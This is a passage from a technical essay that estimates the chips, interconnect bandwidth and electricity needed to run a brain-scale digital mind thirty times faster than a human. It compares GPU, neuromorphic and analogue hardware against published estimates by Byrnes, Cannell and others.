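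A digital mind trained from scratch may not have these delays to exploit. In most AI networks, each layer needs the previous layer's results before it can start. Designers could build in delays, but the mind would have to learn to work with them.

### More copies or one faster mind?

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, argues that adding GPUs lets you run more minds but doesn't make any of them faster. By his estimate, a GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at human speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it, so running one mind takes about a thousand GPUs. Together they can do a thousand times as much arithmetic as the mind needs, but this doesn't speed it up because the GPUs are limited by how fast they can read synapses from memory.

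Extra chips can run more copies of the mind. Once a GPU has read the strength of a synapse, it can apply that number to a thousand copies almost as easily as to one, so a thousand GPUs could run a thousand copies at human speed. Cannell concludes that a million GPUs would run still more copies, but would not run one copy a thousand times faster.

His argument assumes that the network reads every synapse at every step, as most AI networks do, with steps of about 10 milliseconds. On that assumption, the H100's figures roughly support the first half of his claim. A set of 1,250 H100s takes 24 milliseconds to read all the synapses, so it would run one mind at a little under half human speed. The chips also have spare arithmetic capacity, but only enough for about 150 copies, if each copy needs two FLOP per synapse. The copies would have to keep identical synapses, so they would lose this advantage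 if they each learned different things.

The second half of his claim holds for a speedup of 1,000 but not for a speedup of 30. A million H100s would need 30 microseconds to read the synapses once. At a thousand times human speed, each step would last only 10 microseconds, and the chips would also have to exchange their results in that time. At thirty times human speed, each step would last 333 microseconds. About 90,000 H100s could read all the synapses in that time, or 180,000 if exchanging results took half of each step. This would be a very inefficient way to run one mind, but companies have already built or planned clusters of that size.

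The number falls further if the program can skip idle synapses. At one spike a second, only about 1 percent of the synapses receive a spike during a 10-millisecond step, which is why the earlier estimate for the reference case was a few thousand to 30,000 chips. Cannell's argument is strongest against a digital mind built like today's AI models, in which most units are active at every step, and weaker against one whose units fire as rarely as the brain's neurons.

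### How many spikes have to leave the chip

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the amount of communication inside brains and supercomputers. It measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used by a benchmark called Graph 500. In the benchmark, a computer builds a huge random network of points joined by lines, called edges. It then starts from one point and follows the edges outward until it has found every point it can reach. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

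A spike crossing a synapse is similar to a computer following an edge, so the brain's score is its number of synaptic events a second:

*1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS*

When AI Impacts made this estimate, the best computer scored 0.23 × 10^14, near the bottom of the brain's range. By 2021 the record was about 10^14, which matches the reference case at human speed. Running thirty times faster would require 3 × 10^15, thirty times that record.

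The comparison probably underestimates computers, because the two ends of an edge in a random network are usually on different chips, while most connections in a brain are short. AI Impacts acknowledges that a network with more local connections should be somewhat easier to search. Byrnes argues that it would be much easier, and tries to calculate by how much.

Byrnes imagines dividing a brain among 400 chips, so that each simulates a cube about 13.5 millimetres across. Most connections begin and end inside the same cube. The rest are either long-distance fibres or short fibres that cross from one cube into the next. The brain has about 160,000 kilometres of long-distance fibres. If each is five centimetres long, there are about 3 billion of them, and at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second they carry 0.3 to 6 billion messages a second. The boundaries between the cubes have a total area of 0.22 square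 metres, and Byrnes estimates that about 350 billion short fibres cross each square metre. These short fibres carry 8 to 160 billion messages a second, so they account for nearly all the traffic between chips.

The total is 2,000 to 4,000 times lower than AI Impacts' figure. Part of the reduction comes from counting each long fibre once, even if it connects to thousands of neurons at its far end. A computer has to send only one message along such a fibre, and the receiving chip can look up the individual synapses.

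The weak point in this estimate is the number of fibres per square metre. At Byrnes's request, a colleague counted them in three small samples of scanned cortex and got 6 trillion, about 17 times higher than Byrnes's figure. Byrnes suspects that the brain's other tissue is less densely packed, or that his figure for the total length of wiring is wrong. With the higher density, the reduction is only about 140- to 240-fold.

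The uncertainty matters for the reference case, which divides the brain among 1,250 chips. Each chip simulates a cube about 9 millimetres across, and the boundaries between the cubes total a third of a square metre. The table assumes one spike a second per fibre, a speed-up of 30 times and 12 bytes per message, the size that Simula and colleagues used. For comparison, the network links on a LineShine node carry about 200 gigabytes a second.

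| Assumption about the wiring | Data leaving each chip per second | Share of a LineShine node's links |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, with Byrnes's lower fibre density | 33 GB | 17% |
| Cubes, with the density from cortex samples | 560 GB | 280% |
| Every synaptic event crosses between chips | 29,000 GB | 14,000% |

Existing links could easily carry the traffic at the lower density. They would be nearly three times too slow at the higher density, but better links or more compact messages could make up the difference. A 30-fold speedup looks unachievable only under the last assumption, which treats the brain as a random network.

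Sending data mostly between neighbours also makes the messages larger. With the lower density, each chip would send about a megabyte per step, mainly to the six chips whose cubes touch its own, and networks handle messages of that size efficiently. But in CerebroSim, each process sends spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, out of nearly 295,000. Long fibres may carry little of the data, but they go to many different places, so they can still produce many small messages.

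Adding chips increases the traffic leaving each one, but only slowly. With more chips, each simulates a smaller cube of tissue, which has more boundary for its volume, so a larger share of spikes has to leave the chip. If engineers used thirty times as many chips to run thirty times faster, the data leaving each chip per second would rise only about threefold, because the total boundary area grows with the cube root of the number of chips. The time allowed for each message would shrink by the full factor of 30.

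### Thirty years in 140 days

Byrnes also makes a more direct estimate, based on AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*. By his figures, training took 14 days and about 10^23 FLOP. Thirty years of thought in the reference case take 10^24 FLOP, ten times as many, so the same hardware could finish in 140 days, a speed-up of about 78 times.

The reference case would be hard to run at that speed. If 400 chips shared the synapses, each would need 250 gigabytes of memory and would have to read about 20 terabytes a second, more than twice what a B200 can read. Byrnes could reply that a better program would need less memory, bandwidth and computation. He expects engineers to find algorithms that do the brain's work with far fewer operations than Carlsmith estimates.

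He also points to the speed advantage of chips over neurons. If chips are ten million times faster, engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run a mind a hundred times faster. This estimate has the same weakness as others based on clock speed, since delays between chips may use up the advantage first.

AlphaStar is also poor evidence that a single mind could run this fast. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that such systems learn quickly because many copies play at once. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered its games within hours by running hundreds or thousands of players in parallel, each at an ordinary pace of perhaps 0.05 seconds a move. AlphaStar trained in a similar way. A large cluster could get through its 10^23 FLOP in 14 days because the work divided into separate games.

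Byrnes accepts that his estimate holds only if a brain-like program can be split across chips as easily as AlphaStar's training was. Unless copies of a mind could pool what they learned, a mind that lives thirty years in 140 days would have to live those years in order. Its chips would then have to compute each simulated millisecond and exchange the results within 13 microseconds.

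## How much power would the year take?

Estimates for the reference case range from about 100 kilowatts, roughly what eighty American homes use, to about 8 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), more than any data centre now draws. The low figure includes only the power for the arithmetic the mind needs. The high figure is based on the measured speed of the Digital Brain, scaled up so that thirty years fit into one.

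The calculation starts from a simple formula:

*power = FLOP/s at human speed × speed-up factor ÷ FLOP per joule*

The first two terms give the number of operations the machine must do each second. FLOP per joule is the number of operations the hardware performs with each joule of energy. Chip makers usually quote FLOP/s per watt, which is the same number.

This formula describes chips that do useful arithmetic at full speed all the time, and real chips don't. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program actually uses. At 25 percent utilisation, the job takes four times as many chips and roughly four times the power. (A waiting chip draws less than a busy one, so this is slightly pessimistic.) A data centre also spends electricity on cooling and loses some in converting it to the voltages that chips need. Overhead is the site's total power divided by the power of its computers.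 With both corrections, the formula becomes:

*power = (FLOP/s at human speed × speed-up factor × overhead) ÷ (FLOP per joule × utilisation)*

### Counting only the arithmetic

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its newest data-centre GPU, describe a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the chips. With 16-bit numbers, the site performs 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at its peak, or 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Each GPU and its share of the other equipment use 2.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for the older H100, but that figure covers only the chip.

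The reference case needs 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s to fit thirty years into one. At Rubin's peak efficiency, that takes 19 kilowatts. Assuming 25 percent utilisation and 30 percent overhead, the power rises to 98 kilowatts. Large training runs often achieve higher utilisation, but they process many examples at once, and a single mind gives each chip less to do at a time. If NVIDIA's 100-megawatt figure already includes cooling, the estimate falls to 75 kilowatts.

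A 100-kilowatt machine would use about 160 times as much power as the 600 watts needed by hardware as efficient as a brain. The result depends directly on how much computation a mind takes, and Carlsmith's range for that spans four orders of magnitude.

| FLOP/s at human speed | FLOP/s to live thirty years in one | Power at peak efficiency | Power in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 190 W | 1 kW |
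| 10^15 (reference case) | 3 × 10^16 | 19 kW | 100 kW |
| 10^17 | 3 × 10^18 | 1.9 MW | 10 MW |

If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, Rubin at its peak would already be about three times as efficient as the brain. If it takes 10^17, the brain would be thousands of times more efficient than Rubin. Claims about how far chips lag behind brains therefore depend mostly on how much computation we assume the brain does.

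The number format matters almost as much. With 8-bit numbers, NVIDIA rates the same site at 7 × 10^20 operations a second, which would cut the 19 kilowatts to 4.3. Chip makers sometimes inflate such ratings by counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips. This rating appears to exclude them, because it is about 3.5 times the previous generation's, the same ratio SemiAnalysis gives for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip skips no multiplications. With 32-bit numbers, each GPU performs only 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of its 16-bit speed, which would raise the 19 kilowatts to 580.

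Rubin is so fast at low precision because most of its circuits multiply matrices of short numbers. A digital mind would get that speed only if engineers could express its computation as such multiplications. This seems plausible for a mind trained from scratch, since today's AI models already run that way. It is harder for a brain emulation. Lu and colleagues, for example, store the Digital Brain's voltages and synapse strengths as 32-bit numbers, and their program spends much of its time following individual spikes to scattered synapses.

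### Powering the memory

A few dozen GPUs would be enough for the arithmetic, but they could not hold 100 terabytes of synapses. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 12 petabytes of GPU memory, so the synapses would fill 1/120 of it. That share is about 333 GPUs and 830 kilowatts, or 1.1 megawatts with 30 percent overhead. Holding the synapses on H100s would take 1,250 of them, which draw about 700 watts each. If the rest of the servers and the cooling double that power, the total is 1.75 megawatts. Holding the mind in memory therefore takes between one and two megawatts, ten to twenty times as much power as its arithmetic.

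On paper, Rubin's memory is fast enough to run the mind at 30 times human speed. The whole site can read 800 petabytes a second, or its entire memory 67 times a second. A mind that reads each synapse once per subjective second could therefore run at most 67 times as fast as a person, compared with 42 times on H100s. At 30 times human speed, it would use 45 percent of the bandwidth, or 90 percent if learning meant writing every synapse back after reading it.

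The 333 GPUs would use a little over 2 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. Measured utilisation in large simulations is similar. CerebroSim, the Chinese network with 100 trillion synapses, averaged about 1 percent of its machine's peak. At 1 percent utilisation, the formula for the reference case gives 2.4 megawatts.

Living faster could save energy, because the memory has to stay switched on at any speed. Living thirty years at human speed would keep the same GPUs running thirty times as long as living them in one year. Idle chips draw less power, so the saving would be less than thirtyfold, but it could still be large. The usual rule that speed raises power and leaves total energy unchanged holds only for hardware whose power use falls in proportion to its workload.

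One to two megawatts is probably too low for a simulation of spiking neurons. At seven bytes per synapse, as in the fastest simulation of a small circuit, the Rubin figure becomes 7.6 megawatts. Scattered memory access, the main known inefficiency of such programs, raises the reference case to between a few thousand and 30,000 H100s, which would draw about 4 to 42 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. This range seems the most reasonable estimate for a copied brain on present hardware because it allows for that inefficiency, though it still assumes better software than anyone has run at that size.

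### Scaling up the Digital Brain

The Digital Brain's measured speed gives a much higher figure. It used 14,012 GPUs, each with a peak of 10.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Lu and colleagues do not report the GPUs' power draw. At an assumed 300 watts each, which is typical of data-centre GPUs with that performance, they would draw 4.2 megawatts in total.

The machine took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so each simulated second consumed about 270 million joules, or 76 kilowatt-hours, as much as a large electric car's battery holds. A real brain uses 20 joules per second. To run thirty times faster than a brain, the simulation would have to run 1,950 times faster than it did. If power rose in proportion, it would need 8.2 gigawatts, not counting the ordinary processors, the network and the cooling.

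The estimate depends on how often the neurons fire and how many synapses the network has. If the neurons fired 30 times a second instead of 7, the machine would need 15 gigawatts. The Digital Brain has fewer than half as many synapses as the reference case. Lu and colleagues found from their tests that ten times as many synapses per neuron would take about nine times as much hardware. Bringing the network up to 100 trillion synapses would therefore roughly double the power, to more than 16 gigawatts.

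Nobody could reach the speed this way. A 1,950-fold increase would take 27 million GPUs, each simulating only about 3,100 neurons, and all of them would have to exchange spikes every 33 microseconds. Lu and colleagues found that a smaller network kept getting faster as they went from 100 to 500 GPUs, but a fivefold increase is weak evidence for what would happen with a 1,950-fold one. In another test, they gave every GPU 15 million neurons and raised the number of GPUs from 20 to 1,000. Each step took longer on the larger machines, partly because the same spikes had to go to more places.

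Simulating thirty years would take 72 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of energy. The original machine would use the same amount over 1,950 years, at a steady 4.2 megawatts.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Scaling up the Digital Brain gives a power estimate 84,000 times as high as counting the arithmetic does. The table breaks down this ratio, using the practical arithmetic estimate, which assumes 25 percent utilisation.

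| | Arithmetic only | Digital Brain | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity occupied per second of brain activity | 4 × 10^15 FLOP | 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP | × 2,500 |
| FLOP per joule at peak | 1.6 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^10 | × 44 |
| Overhead | 1.3 | not counted | ÷ 1.3 |
| Power for thirty years in one | 98 kW | 8.2 GW | × 84,000 |

Most of the difference comes from computing capacity that the Digital Brain tied up but didn't use. In each step, its program updates four kinds of synaptic current for every neuron, plus a noise current and the voltage. If that takes about 50 operations per neuron, 86 billion neurons at a thousand steps a second need 4.3 × 10^15 FLOP for each second of brain activity. Delivering the spikes adds perhaps another 10^15. The total is about five times the reference case, but in the 65 seconds the GPUs took to simulate each second, they could have done about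 2,000 times that much arithmetic. They were evidently idle for nearly all of the time. Lu and colleagues also name memory access and the communication of spikes as the main bottlenecks.

Newer chips would help with this less than the factor of 44 suggests. When a program is waiting for memory, bytes read per joule matter more than FLOP per joule. The Digital Brain's GPUs could each read 819 gigabytes a second, or 2.7 gigabytes per joule at 300 watts. Rubin reads 8 gigabytes per joule, about three times as much. If memory were the only thing limiting the simulation's speed, Rubin would lower the 8.2 gigawatts to a little under 3.

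Programs that leave less of the hardware idle would have to close the rest of the gap. Some of it should be easy to close, for instance by storing each synapse next to the processor that needs it, as the Graphcore simulation did. Whether anyone can do this for a whole brain depends as much on communication as on power.

### Byrnes's 200 kilowatts and Cannell's one

Byrnes estimated that a computer would need 200 kilowatts to run a brain at human speed. He divided 10^15 FLOP/s by an efficiency of 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Running the brain thirty times faster on the same hardware would take 6 megawatts.

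Byrnes was objecting to double counting. Cotra had multiplied her estimate of a lifetime's computation by about a thousand, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replied that Carlsmith's figure is already in FLOP, the unit in which people measure and pay for computing, so a real chip's energy use already includes its inefficiency. Multiplying by another thousand would turn 200 kilowatts into 200 megawatts for no good reason. This argument holds whatever the correct efficiency is.

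The efficiency figure was wrong, though. A commenter pointed out that a single A100 performs more than 10^15 operations a second on 250 watts, which makes the estimate a thousand times too high. Byrnes replied that he seemed to have taken his number from a list of supercomputers. He guessed that the chip was more efficient mainly because it specialises in matrix arithmetic, while supercomputers also have to fetch arbitrary numbers from memory. He agreed that the GPU was the better comparison and added a note of doubt to his post.

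Byrnes's efficiency figure was low even for supercomputers. The American supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, which is sixteen times his figure. But the commenter's figure is a peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, with no allowance for memory. At the commenter's rate, a mind running thirty times faster than a person would need only 7.5 kilowatts. The gap between 7.5 kilowatts and 6 megawatts in this exchange is a smaller version of the gap between the power needed for arithmetic alone and the power needed to run a whole machine.

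Cannell estimated that a digital mind would draw one kilowatt, which is each copy's share when a thousand GPUs draw one megawatt and run a thousand copies at human speed. A single copy running alone would still need all the GPUs, so it would draw much more than one kilowatt.

Thirty kilowatts would power thirty copies that each live one year, but a single mind of Cannell's kind running thirty times faster would need far more. It would occupy 90,000 to 180,000 H100s, which would draw 130 to 250 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Most of that power is unnecessary if the program can skip idle synapses.

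### Does energy rule out a superintelligence?

Some researchers think that even one human-level mind would take more power than any country has. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy use makes a machine much more intelligent than people very unlikely on present kinds of chip. They call their formula the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

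*power = power of one brain × relative efficiency × number of brains × superiority*

The estimate multiplies four numbers. The first is the power one brain uses, 12 watts. The second is relative efficiency, which is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same work, estimated at 2.7 × 10^13. The third is the number of brains, set at 8 billion on the assumption that a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole. The fourth is superiority, set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts. If the machine only has to surpass one person, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, which is still about 800 times US generating capacity.

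Almost everything depends on the relative efficiency, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran 30,000 times slower than real tissue. (There is a slip along the way. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, and they use 9 × 10^8. Correcting it makes their results four times smaller, which does not affect their conclusion.)

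Part of the simulation's power demand comes from the old machine it ran on, which by the paper's figures managed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, close to the efficiency that Byrnes later doubted. Rubin's peak efficiency is about 300 times higher. Most of the rest comes from the simulation's level of detail. Scaled up to a human brain, it would occupy 4 × 10^23 FLOP of capacity for every second of brain activity, which is 400 million times the reference case and 400 times the level that Carlsmith thought a mind was unlikely to exceed. Even at Rubin's peak efficiency, it would need about 260 gigawatts at human speed and 8,000 gigawatts at thirty times that speed.

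Stiefel and Coggan believe that a mind needs close to this much detail. They argue that equal intelligence requires equal computation, whatever the design, just as an ox and a car must do the same work to pull the same cart. They say highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". They allow that a less literal copy of the brain might save a factor of a thousand, which would not be enough. They also consider their figure a lower bound, because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out learning, glial cells and many processes inside neurons.

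The comparison with the cart is circular. As with the circuit in a crab's stomach, simulating the biology may take far more computation than performing the same function directly. Byrnes gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, or far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

Counting only arithmetic, and with the practical corrections included, the reference case takes about 3.3 kilowatts at human speed, 270 times the power of a 12-watt brain. If we replace the relative efficiency in the Erasi equation with 270, a machine three times as capable as one person needs about 10 kilowatts. A machine three times as capable as 8 billion people needs 78 terawatts, 65 times American generating capacity. The equation still rules out a superintelligence that must match all of humanity brain for brain, but this requirement is itself doubtful.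 Most people spend most of their time on things unrelated to solving humanity's problems, and Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people together do not think ten times as much as one.

Their argument is stronger against a brain emulation. If copying a person required simulating ion channels and protein networks throughout the brain, thousands of gigawatts would be a fair estimate for running a fast copy on present chips, and nobody could supply that much power. Those who think a digital mind's power needs could be met are assuming that it can do without such detail.

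Cannell and a commenter disagreed about how much energy efficiency matters, but both thought that a machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would be impractical and that one a thousand times less efficient would not be. The arithmetic estimate, 160 times less efficient than a 20-watt brain, is well within the range they considered practical. The Digital Brain, about 14 million times less efficient, falls between their two thresholds.

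### The electricity bill

Byrnes put the cost of his 200 kilowatts at $20 an hour, which implies 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table applies that rate to a full year.

| Estimate for thirty years in one | Power | Energy in MWh | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware as efficient as a brain | 600 W | 5.3 | $530 |
| Arithmetic only, in practice | 100 kW | 880 | $88,000 |
| Enough GPUs to hold the synapses | 1 to 2 MW | 8,800 to 17,500 | $0.9 to $1.8 million |
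| A few thousand to 30,000 H100s | 4 to 42 MW | 35,000 to 370,000 | $3.5 to $37 million |
| Digital Brain, scaled up | 8.2 GW | 72 million | $7.2 billion |

A technology company could easily pay any of these sums except the one in the last row. Even $1.8 million comes to $60,000 per subjective year, about one year's pay for many employees.

Renting the chips would cost far more than powering them. Cannell estimated that a data-centre GPU rents for about $20,000 a year or more. At that rate, 1,250 GPUs would cost $25 million for the year, and their electricity about $1.5 million. A more energy-efficient chip would therefore barely lower the total unless it also replaced several others. Hardware would also be the bigger obstacle for the Digital Brain, because renting 27 million GPUs at the same rate would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

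Chips will presumably keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips gain about 40 percent a year in FLOP per joule. At that pace, the 100 kilowatts for arithmetic would fall to 10 in about seven years. The power needed for memory would probably fall more slowly, because a chip's memory tends to grow less than its arithmetic speed.

### Data centres and training runs

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The arithmetic for a lifetime in a year would take about a ten-thousandth of that power. Storing the synapses would take 0.1 to 0.2 percent of it, so the site could power 500 to 900 such minds at once. Even 42 megawatts is less than a twentieth of the site's capacity.

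Running the Digital Brain at thirty times human speed would take 8.2 gigawatts, the power of nearly nine sites the size of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months. If that continued, a site large enough would open in about two and a half years. Even with enough electricity, however, the simulation could not run at the required speed.

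The computation is also well within what companies already buy. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Thirty years of thought in the reference case take about 10^24 FLOP, so Grok 4's training computation would cover about 500 lifetimes, or five at 10^17 FLOP/s.

If a mind needed about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run at human speed, its first thirty years would take as much computation as training Grok 4. The 2008 roadmap's estimate for a spiking network is only twice that rate. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is 2,000 times the first figure and would put a lifetime well beyond any known training run. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years, but it is far from certain that spending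 and power supplies could keep up for that long.

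## Could other hardware do it on less power?

Simulating a lifetime in a year takes megawatts on GPUs, mainly because they have to hold the synapse data in memory and move it to the arithmetic circuits. The arithmetic itself needs only about 100 kilowatts. Hardware that stores each synapse beside the circuit that uses it could save much of the remaining power.

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that sending one bit one millimetre along a chip's wires takes about 100 femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules). A large GPU's memory is about three centimetres from its arithmetic circuits, so fetching a one-byte synapse takes about 24,000 fJ. One arithmetic operation takes about 600 fJ at Rubin's peak efficiency. In the reference case, the machine fetches 3 × 10^15 synapses a second, which would take 72 kilowatts in the wires alone, compared with 19 kilowatts for the arithmetic at Rubin's peak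 efficiency.

The program needs even more power if it reads every synapse at every step. Cannell calculates that reading a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Running it thirty times faster would take 9 megawatts. In a brain, the synapses stay where they are and only spikes travel. By his count, a brain has about 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so it moves about 10,000 times less data over long distances.

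Neuromorphic hardware is laid out in a similar way. If a synapse's memory is one millimetre from its circuit instead of thirty, fetching the byte takes 800 fJ. The circuits also do most of their work only when spikes arrive, and the networks that join the chips suit very small messages. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a spike message of 40 bits. The router copies it only where the paths to its destinations divide, so the sender does not have to send a separate message to every chip.

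### SpiNNaker, Hala Point and BrainScaleS

SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, has about a million small processor cores on 57,600 chips. *Scalability in Neural Control of Musculoskeletal Robots* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that one chip draws about 1 watt and simulates 10,000 simple neurons in real time. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) says the full machine could simulate roughly 1 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses. The machine's 1,200 boards would draw about 60 kilowatts, at about 50 watts each.

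SpiNNaker (Spiking Neural Network Architecture) is less brain-like than its name suggests. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) points out that it uses ordinary processor cores and largely the same memory hierarchy as a conventional computer. Its main innovation is the network that carries the spikes. Engineers designed it to run at human speed, so each core typically simulates one millisecond of activity per millisecond of real time, then exchanges spikes with the others.

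Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 cores per chip. Scholze and colleagues report that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and process more than 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, in one-millisecond steps. The chip's baseline power is under 250 milliwatts. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) uses 390 milliwatts as a conservative figure for a working system, based on a language-modelling test. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), a full-scale machine will have 70,000 chips. That would be enough to simulate about an eighth of the brain's neurons.

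Intel's Hala Point packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel gives its capacity as 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and its maximum power as 2,600 watts. Intel claims that it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. The 20-fold figure is consistent with Intel's stated rate of 240 trillion neuron operations a second, or about 209,000 per neuron. At 20 times human speed, that rate allows each neuron about 10,000 updates per simulated second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. But these figures are rated capacities, not measurements from running a known network, and Intel says it did not intend Hala Point for modelling brains.

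BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, gives each neuron an analogue circuit whose voltage rises and falls as the neuron's would, instead of calculating that voltage as a digital chip does. The circuits respond about a thousand times faster than biology, so thirty years would take 11 days. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that each wafer (an uncut disc of silicon) holds 384 chips and that spikes travel between them through wiring on the wafer itself.

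That speed is more than a lifetime in a year requires, but engineers could not easily use the excess to simulate more synapses with each circuit. Each synapse in an analogue machine needs its own circuit, so a whole brain would need 10^14 of them, whereas a digital circuit can serve thousands of synapses in turn. Analogue circuits are also harder to adapt to a new neuron model. Mayr, Höppner and Furber (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, call the flexibility of ordinary processors a major advantage over analogue designs.

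### Scaling two machines up to a brain

The table shows the estimated power needed to run a whole brain thirty times faster than a person, based on two machines and two ways of scaling them up. The estimates exclude cooling.

| Machine | Scaled by neurons | Scaled by synapses |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 260 MW | 1.8 GW |
| Hala Point | 290 kW | 2 MW |

On SpiNNaker, 86 billion neurons at 10,000 per chip would need 8.6 million chips and 8.6 megawatts at human speed. Running thirty times faster would take thirty times as many chips, if each handled a thirtieth as many neurons. The synapse figure multiplies SpiNNaker's measured energy of about 600 nanojoules per synaptic event (a nanojoule is a million fJ) by the reference case's 3 × 10^15 events a second.

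The brain's neurons would fill 75 Hala Point systems, which would draw 194 kilowatts at 20 times human speed. Reaching 30 times would take 50% more systems. The brain's synapses would fill 781 systems, which would draw 2 megawatts. Each of those 781 systems would hold only a tenth of its maximum number of neurons, so by Intel's claims they should easily reach 30 times human speed.

The results differ because the machines' neuron ratings are based on far fewer connections than a brain has. Hala Point has room for about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with about 1,160 in the reference case. The same effect appears on SpiNNaker, where researchers needed 576 chips on 12 boards to run the standard square millimetre of cortex, with its 77,169 neurons, in real time. That is 134 neurons per chip instead of 10,000. Each neuron in that circuit has nearly 4,000 synapses, and the simulation uses steps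 of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1. Senk and colleagues report that an earlier attempt, in 2018, had to run twenty times slower than real time because of how the software spread neurons across the machine.

Neurons can be a tighter limit than synapses. A SpiNNaker2 chip can process about 12,000 synaptic events per neuron per second, ten times as many as the reference case needs, so it would run out of neurons first. At 390 milliwatts per chip, enough chips to process the reference case's synaptic events would draw about 650 kilowatts, but enough to simulate its neurons would draw about 6.7 megawatts. These estimates are rough because the per-chip power figure comes from a different kind of work.

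The 781 Hala Point systems would draw up to 2 megawatts, which is no better than the 1 to 2 megawatts for enough GPUs to hold the synapses. But the GPU estimate rises to 4 to 42 megawatts after allowing for the slow, scattered memory access of a spiking simulation, which Hala Point largely avoids. Hala Point could also draw less than its maximum. At one spike a second per neuron, a full system running thirty times faster than a brain would process 3.8 trillion synaptic events a second, about 1 percent of its rated 380 trillion. However, the 781 systems would contain 900,000 chips, and nobody has shown that so many could exchange spikes fast enough.

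### How efficient have these machines been in practice?

The systems can be compared directly on the standard cortical circuit. Senk and colleagues collected measurements of the energy each system used per synaptic event, counting all the power it drew while the simulation ran, including power for communication. The last column gives this energy multiplied by the reference case's 3 × 10^15 events a second.

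| System | Year | Energy per synaptic event | Power for a lifetime in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 470 nJ | 1.4 GW |
| SpiNNaker | 2019 | 600 nJ | 1.8 GW |
| Two AMD EPYC processors | 2022 | 330 nJ | 1 GW |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 74 nJ | 220 MW |
| neuroAIx (35 FPGA boards) | 2023 | 48 nJ | 140 MW |
| Human brain, at 20 watts | – | 0.0002 nJ | 600 W |

Neuromorphic machines were not clearly more energy-efficient than GPUs on this circuit. Senk and colleagues find that energy use depended more on when researchers published a result than on the type of hardware. SpiNNaker came close to the V100's efficiency despite using much older technology. Its manufacturing process is rated at 130 nanometres and the V100's at 12, and smaller numbers generally mean more efficient transistors.

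Even the best of these results implies 140 megawatts, well above the 4 to 42 megawatts estimated for H100s. Part of the energy goes on updating every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, whether or not it receives a spike. A whole-brain simulation might work with fewer updates, but it would also have to send spikes much further. These measurements suggest that the lower estimates depend on software and hardware considerably better than anyone has demonstrated on a realistic circuit.

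### The least energy a computer can use

Any computer that erases information must give off some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum for one bit:

*energy = k × T × ln 2*

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or three millionths of a femtojoule. A bit may be 0 or 1 before the computer erases it, but it is always 0 afterwards. Under the laws of physics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the lost difference between 0 and 1 has to end up in the surroundings as heat.

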